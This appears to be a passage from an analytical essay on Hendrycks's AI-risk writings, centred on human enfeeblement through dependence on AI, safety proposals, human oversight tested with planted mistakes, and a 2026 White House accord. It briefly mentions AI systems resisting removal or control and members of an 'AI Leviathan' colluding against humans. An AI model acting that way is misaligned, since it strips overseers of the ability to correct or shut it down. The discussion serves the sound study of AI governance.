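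Applying the formula to enfeeblement in this way is an inference. Hendrycks and Mazeika had the loss of control of a strong AI system in mind when they introduced the ability to cope. In the textbook, Hendrycks illustrates it with medical care for someone who slips on a wet floor. He comes closer to enfeeblement when he suggests reducing people's dependence on AI as one way to limit the damage from AI systems that pursue badly chosen goals, but he counts this as lowering vulnerability, which is in the formula's numerator. Both placements are sensible, because dependence makes a failure more harmful and lost know-how makes it harder to repair. If vulnerability doubled while the ability to cope halved, the notional risk would be four times as great.

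The inference has one serious weakness, because AI systems can cope with disasters too. Suppose the formula's numerator is 12 and people's ability to cope is 4, so the risk is 3. After the handover, people's ability falls to 1, but AI systems contribute 8. If the two simply add up, the total is 9 and the risk falls to about 1.3. Enfeebled people would then be safer in most emergencies than their capable grandparents were, because machines would reroute the power and dispatch the ambulances.

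They would be much less safe in an emergency that also disabled the machines. The ability to cope would then be only 1, and the risk would be 12, four times what it was before the handover. The cause could be a fault shared by all the leading AI systems, a war in which each side attacked the other's data centres, or a solar storm strong enough to knock out the power grid, which the textbook lists among disasters that have not yet happened.

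A government might easily overlook the danger, since in a typical year it would see only improvement. Hendrycks points out that typical cases are misleading when disasters are rare and very large. In one of his charts, most events have an impact below 10, and adding a single event with an impact of 10,000 raises the average from about 4 to about 14 while the median barely moves. Similarly, a country that judged its resilience by the median flood would conclude that enfeeblement had been beneficial.

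This version of the argument also fits Hendrycks's account of how catastrophes happen. He thinks societies often "drift into failure" when several problems combine, none of which would have been fatal alone. In his example, an AI race leads a company to neglect security, and someone steals its model and uses it to release a deadly pathogen. Enfeeblement could easily contribute to such a disaster if hospitals had forgotten how to manage an epidemic without AI. But this kind of argument relies mostly on the other disaster for its force. It shows that enfeeblement could contribute to an existential catastrophe, as the 2022 paper claimed, and leaves open whether enfeeblement would be one by itself.

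### Dependence that people choose

Someone might accept all this and still object that dependence on AI seems to wrong no one if a whole population would rather have AI systems look after it and understands what it is giving up. Adults give up skills whenever they like, and nobody thinks it's wrong to forget the French they learned at school.

However, an outcome can be a catastrophe without wronging anyone. A large asteroid, one of the textbook's examples of an unrecoverable disaster, would not violate anyone's rights. Enfeeblement could therefore still be bad even if the objection is correct. But the objection does make it harder to justify preventing enfeeblement by force, because the textbook also suggests that autonomy is an objective good. Hendrycks writes that one should rarely, if ever, conclude that imposing an experience on someone would make her life better, which would make it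 hard to defend requiring adults to study hydraulics.

The objection relies on each handover being voluntary, which it may not be. A more basic problem is that the choice affects people who never make it. Even if every adult in one generation agreed to the handover, their grandchildren would be born into it. John Stuart Mill argued that a man should not be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. A generation that gives up the ability to govern itself does something similar, but most of the freedom it gives up belongs to later generations.

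The philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem complicates this reply. A change as large as the handover would affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or so the people alive would be different from those who would otherwise have lived. If their lives are worth living, they can't say that the handover made them worse off, because without it they would not exist.

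But enfeeblement affects children who already exist, because it passes from one generation to the next through decisions about them, such as whether to keep the engineering college open. If a country closes its colleges, a ten-year-old there is the same child she would have been otherwise, but she has fewer options for what she can become. Each generation of children could complain that the adults of its time had limited their options in this way, and Parfit's problem would not undermine that complaint.

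Every generation closes off some of its children's options. Few parents today have their children taught to shoe horses, and few of those children mind, but they could still take a course in it, and their society could revive the trade if it had to. If enfeebled people could recover their skills within a couple of decades, with an AI system as teacher, then each new generation that declined to do so would in a sense be consenting for itself; otherwise, the first generation would have made the choice for all later ones.

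## The authors' proposed measures and what they would change

An enfeebled society might not recover, so preventing enfeeblement would be safer than relying on recovery. Hendrycks and colleagues end their chapter on the AI race with six proposals for making AI safer and competition less intense. Hendrycks proposes further measures in his paper on natural selection and in his textbook. The three texts rarely connect these measures to enfeeblement, so readers must mostly infer how the measures would affect it.

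### Six proposals for the AI race

Safety regulation would hold all developers to the same standard. A company that can't sell a product without some safety measure has a good reason to develop that measure. In the two-firm game, any penalty greater than 1 for automating would make holding back the better choice for both firms. Hendrycks and colleagues say that governments should write the rules before a catastrophe, that the rules should favor safer companies over those with better lawyers, and that regulators should have independent staff and more than one source of expertise. Enfeeblement would make it hard to find more than one source of expertise, because AI companies and their products might be the only sources left.

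International coordination would serve the same purpose for countries as regulation does for firms. It could consist of informal agreements, shared standards or treaties, and would work best with "robust verification and enforcement mechanisms". Public control of general-purpose AI goes further, in that nations might develop advanced AI together in a single project, as European countries do with particle physics at CERN. This could end the race, but a public AI system with no rivals might still be so convenient that nobody learned to do without it. A public operator could, however, afford to keep a reserve crew for the power grid, while a private company might not.

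Data documentation would require companies to justify and report the sources of the data they use. AI for cyberdefense would detect intruders and malicious programs. Both measures are sensible for other reasons but have little to do with lost skills, though better cyberdefense would protect the machines an enfeebled society relied on. The remaining proposal, meaningful human oversight, would keep people involved in key decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

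Hendrycks and colleagues also describe an ideal world in which developers spend years testing each generation of AI and fitting it into society before starting the next. This slower pace might do more against enfeeblement than any of the six proposals, because experienced people would stay at work longer and a country would have time to notice falling enrollment in its engineering colleges.

### Measures in the other two texts

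In the paper on natural selection, Hendrycks suggests giving AI systems a "moral parliament", a simulated debate among delegates for different moral theories. Each theory gets seats in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. If people give utilitarianism a 40% chance and Kantian ethics and virtue ethics 30% each, those are also their shares of the seats. The delegates bargain and vote, and the system acts on the result. Delegates who cared about autonomy might trade votes to make the system teach people essential skills rather than give them answers. However, customers who wanted answers could switch to a system without a parliament.

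An artificial conscience is a separate module that examines the actions an AI system is considering and blocks the immoral ones. It would be good at stopping theft but poor at preventing enfeeblement, which results from many individually harmless actions. For example, it would have no reason to stop an AI system from doing someone's accounts, however often the system had done them before. Hendrycks also hopes that researchers will learn to read the inner workings of AI systems, perhaps by using other AI systems to inspect them.

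Hendrycks's "AI Leviathan" is an alliance of AI systems and people that would restrain any AI system trying to dominate the rest. He admits that its members might collude against humans, so people would need to keep some leverage over them. One idea is to design AI systems that can't function properly unless people are doing well. This would make AI depend on people, the reverse of enfeeblement, but Hendrycks expects AI systems to eventually evolve out of this dependence. People could also meet this condition without knowing how anything works.

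None of these measures has to work perfectly. Hendrycks compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, which together block the light if their holes are in different places. Enfeeblement is particularly damaging to this strategy because it can weaken every safeguard at once. If four safeguards each independently miss 20% of dangerous faults, only 0.16% get past all four. If the people running the safeguards lose expertise and each safeguard misses 50%, then 6.25% get through, or about 39 times as many.

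The textbook also proposes legal and financial measures. Developers could be held liable for the harm their systems cause, although an AI company could pay only a small part of the damages for a pandemic that killed 1% of people. Liability would be even harder to apply to enfeeblement, because nobody could easily identify which system had caused it.

Taxes could act at an earlier step, when firms decide whether to replace workers with AI. Hendrycks points out that American firms pay payroll tax on workers but not on the AI systems that replace them. Suppose a clerk costs $50,000 in wages and $4,000 in payroll tax, and an AI system could do her job for $52,000. The firm saves $2,000 by replacing her, even though the system costs more than her wages. A $4,000 tax on the system would protect her job, but the same tax would not protect it if the system cost only $5,000.

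The table below lists the six measures for the AI race, then those from the other two texts. The steps are those in the argument that cheap AI leads to lost skill.

| Measure | Step it would interrupt | How |
|---|---|---|
| Safety regulation | Competition makes other firms follow | Careful firms lose nothing to careless ones |
| Data documentation | None directly | Outsiders learn a little more about how a system came about |
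| Meaningful human oversight | People hand over more as events speed up | People keep the final say on key decisions |
| AI for cyberdefense | None directly | Attacks are less likely to disable systems that people need |
| International coordination | Competition, between countries | Countries can go slowly with less fear of falling behind |
| Public control or ownership | Competition | A single public project has no rival to beat |
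| Moral parliament | Reasons to learn weaken | A system might give lessons instead of answers |
| Artificial conscience and inspection | Going back becomes infeasible | Systems are less likely to resist removal |
| AI Leviathan | Going back becomes infeasible | An alliance restrains systems that resist control |
| No rights for AI for several decades | Going back becomes infeasible | The law doesn't stop people from switching systems off |
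| Liability | Competition | Careless developers pay for some of the harm they cause |
| Taxes on AI | AI does tasks more cheaply | Taxes reduce its cost advantage |
| Better resilience to attacks and accidents | Going back becomes infeasible | Society has more time to respond when a system fails |

Most of these measures address competition or control. None directly helps people who have lost their jobs return to their trades, or stops know-how from disappearing.

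### Nobody's job to keep people skilled

The six proposals for the AI race include no measure to preserve human skills, and the other two texts don't propose one either. In the paper on natural selection, Hendrycks writes that making AI systems useful "without eroding our own capabilities" will remain a challenge for designers, because people favor whatever is most useful in the short run. He doesn't say how to meet this challenge.

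In the textbook, Hendrycks writes that freedom from work could be a good thing if society can deal with the problems of purpose and enfeeblement, and he refers readers to his section on national governance for relevant policies. That section covers standards, liability, taxes, public ownership, resilience, competitiveness and information security. Taxes and public ownership could provide for people without jobs, but wouldn't give them a reason to learn. The advice on resilience includes "AI watchdogs" that monitor other AI systems, but not keeping people who can run things when AI fails.

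Two passages elsewhere in the same chapter come closer to addressing enfeeblement. Hendrycks lists education and training among the tools of governance, but he has researchers, developers and policymakers in mind. He also mentions that governments might require medical or legal services to come from human professionals, which would keep people studying those fields, but only as something that might slow economic growth.

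He says retraining programs would be "meaningless" in a world where AI can do every job as cheaply as people can, because there would be no jobs to retrain for. That is true if the purpose is employment, but a program meant to ensure that some people can run a waterworks could succeed even if none of its graduates ever earned a wage from the work.

Such a program need not be expensive. The imaginary country with 1,500 water engineers needs fifty new ones a year. If training takes four years and costs $60,000 per trainee per year, the country would spend $12 million a year on its 200 trainees. A tax on AI could pay for that. It would be harder to give the graduates enough real work to stay competent throughout their careers.

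### Oversight by people who have lost the skill

Human oversight is the proposal most directly relevant to enfeeblement. Hendrycks and colleagues want people to double-check irreversible decisions because AI systems often give reasonable results but not highly reliable ones. Enfeeblement would undermine this proposal more directly than the others, because overseers must be able to recognize a bad decision. The case for oversight also weakens if AI becomes more reliable than the people checking it.

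Suppose an AI system makes 100,000 decisions a year about which hospital patients need an urgent scan, and 5% of them are wrong. Doctors review every decision. They catch 80% of the mistakes and wrongly object to 1% of the correct decisions, so 4,000 of their 4,950 objections a year are right. The system then improves until it makes only ten mistakes a year. The doctors, who are as skilled as before, catch eight of them and object to about 1,000 correct decisions, so fewer than one objection in a hundred is right. The hospital now has a strong reason to end the review.

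It might be wise to continue anyway if mistakes are serious enough. Preventing eight mistaken missile launches would easily justify a thousand needless delays. This supports the authors' focus on key decisions. But the doctors' skill will probably decline, because they used to see thousands of mistakes a year and now see ten. Their eventual successors may never have decided for themselves who needs a scan.

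The overview's introduction contains a good example of oversight that worked. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the captain and the political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo while American ships were dropping depth charges nearby. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and persuaded the captain to wait for orders from Moscow. Hendrycks and colleagues tell the story to show how much depended on luck. It also shows that an overseer needs both authority and the ability to form an independent view of events, as Arkhipov could. An officer whose only information about an attack came from an AI system would have the authority but little basis for using it.

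Oversight could last longer if employers tested the overseers as well as the AI. They could plant known mistakes among the decisions being reviewed, much as airport security adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. Overseers would get practice even when the AI rarely failed, and employers would learn how many mistakes they caught. With fifty planted mistakes a year and a catch rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so a fall to 60% would probably show up within a year. Overseers could also decide some cases before seeing the AI's answer.

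Testing reviewers with planted mistakes would cost more than having someone click "approve", so few firms would do it voluntarily. A law would have to set a minimum share of planted mistakes that reviewers must catch, because if it only required a human in the loop, the cheapest way to comply would be to hire someone who knew nothing about the work. Even then, somebody has to know enough to invent realistic mistakes. If only AI systems can do that, the test measures only whether people notice the mistakes those systems select. Planted mistakes can therefore preserve a skill that people still have, but they can't replace the training of new experts.

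### How far coordination had come by December 2026

The textbook divides international governance into four stages: getting an issue onto the agenda, making policy, putting the policy into effect, and monitoring the results. These stages also help in judging what happened in the United States in 2026. "Pacing the Frontier", an employees' letter from July, belongs to the first stage. A letter can put pressure on companies and governments, but it doesn't give anyone the power to inspect laboratories or impose fines.

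On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the agreement as voluntary. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its summary *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), reports that the agreement is one page long and that the president called the approach "self-policing".

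Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from both. These layers are less independent than the slices of cheese in the earlier calculation, because the committee relies on those reports.

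The accord moved towards the third stage on 3 December, when administration officials met the companies to set dates. According to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for the board committees to meet by then.

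The accord only partly meets the authors' condition of verification. Having an outside auditor is an improvement on companies assessing themselves. But as Business Standard notes, the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could pass audits that measured different things. Nuclear inspections are a stricter model because the inspectors work for an international agency rather than the country they inspect.

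It doesn't meet the condition of enforcement, because companies have only promised to meet the deadlines and aren't legally required to. The signatories are also supposed to meet regularly to develop standards, but Hendrycks and colleagues want an independent regulator. The textbook warns that standards can give too much weight to an industry's interests when the people who write them defer to its expertise.

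The accord is also not international, so a firm in another country can ignore it, and the signatories may use that firm to justify going faster. Hendrycks is encouraged by past treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He is more cautious in the textbook, where he finds few convincing cases of major powers agreeing to limit a technology that had no military substitute.

Even full compliance with the controls would do very little about enfeeblement, because they cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems without permission.

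A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, could look at the problem more broadly. Trump announced it on 4 October, and Crowell & Moring report that it has 120 days, or until about the start of February 2027, to describe the risks and opportunities of AI. It is due to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure, and it could ask them how many of their staff can still do their jobs without AI.
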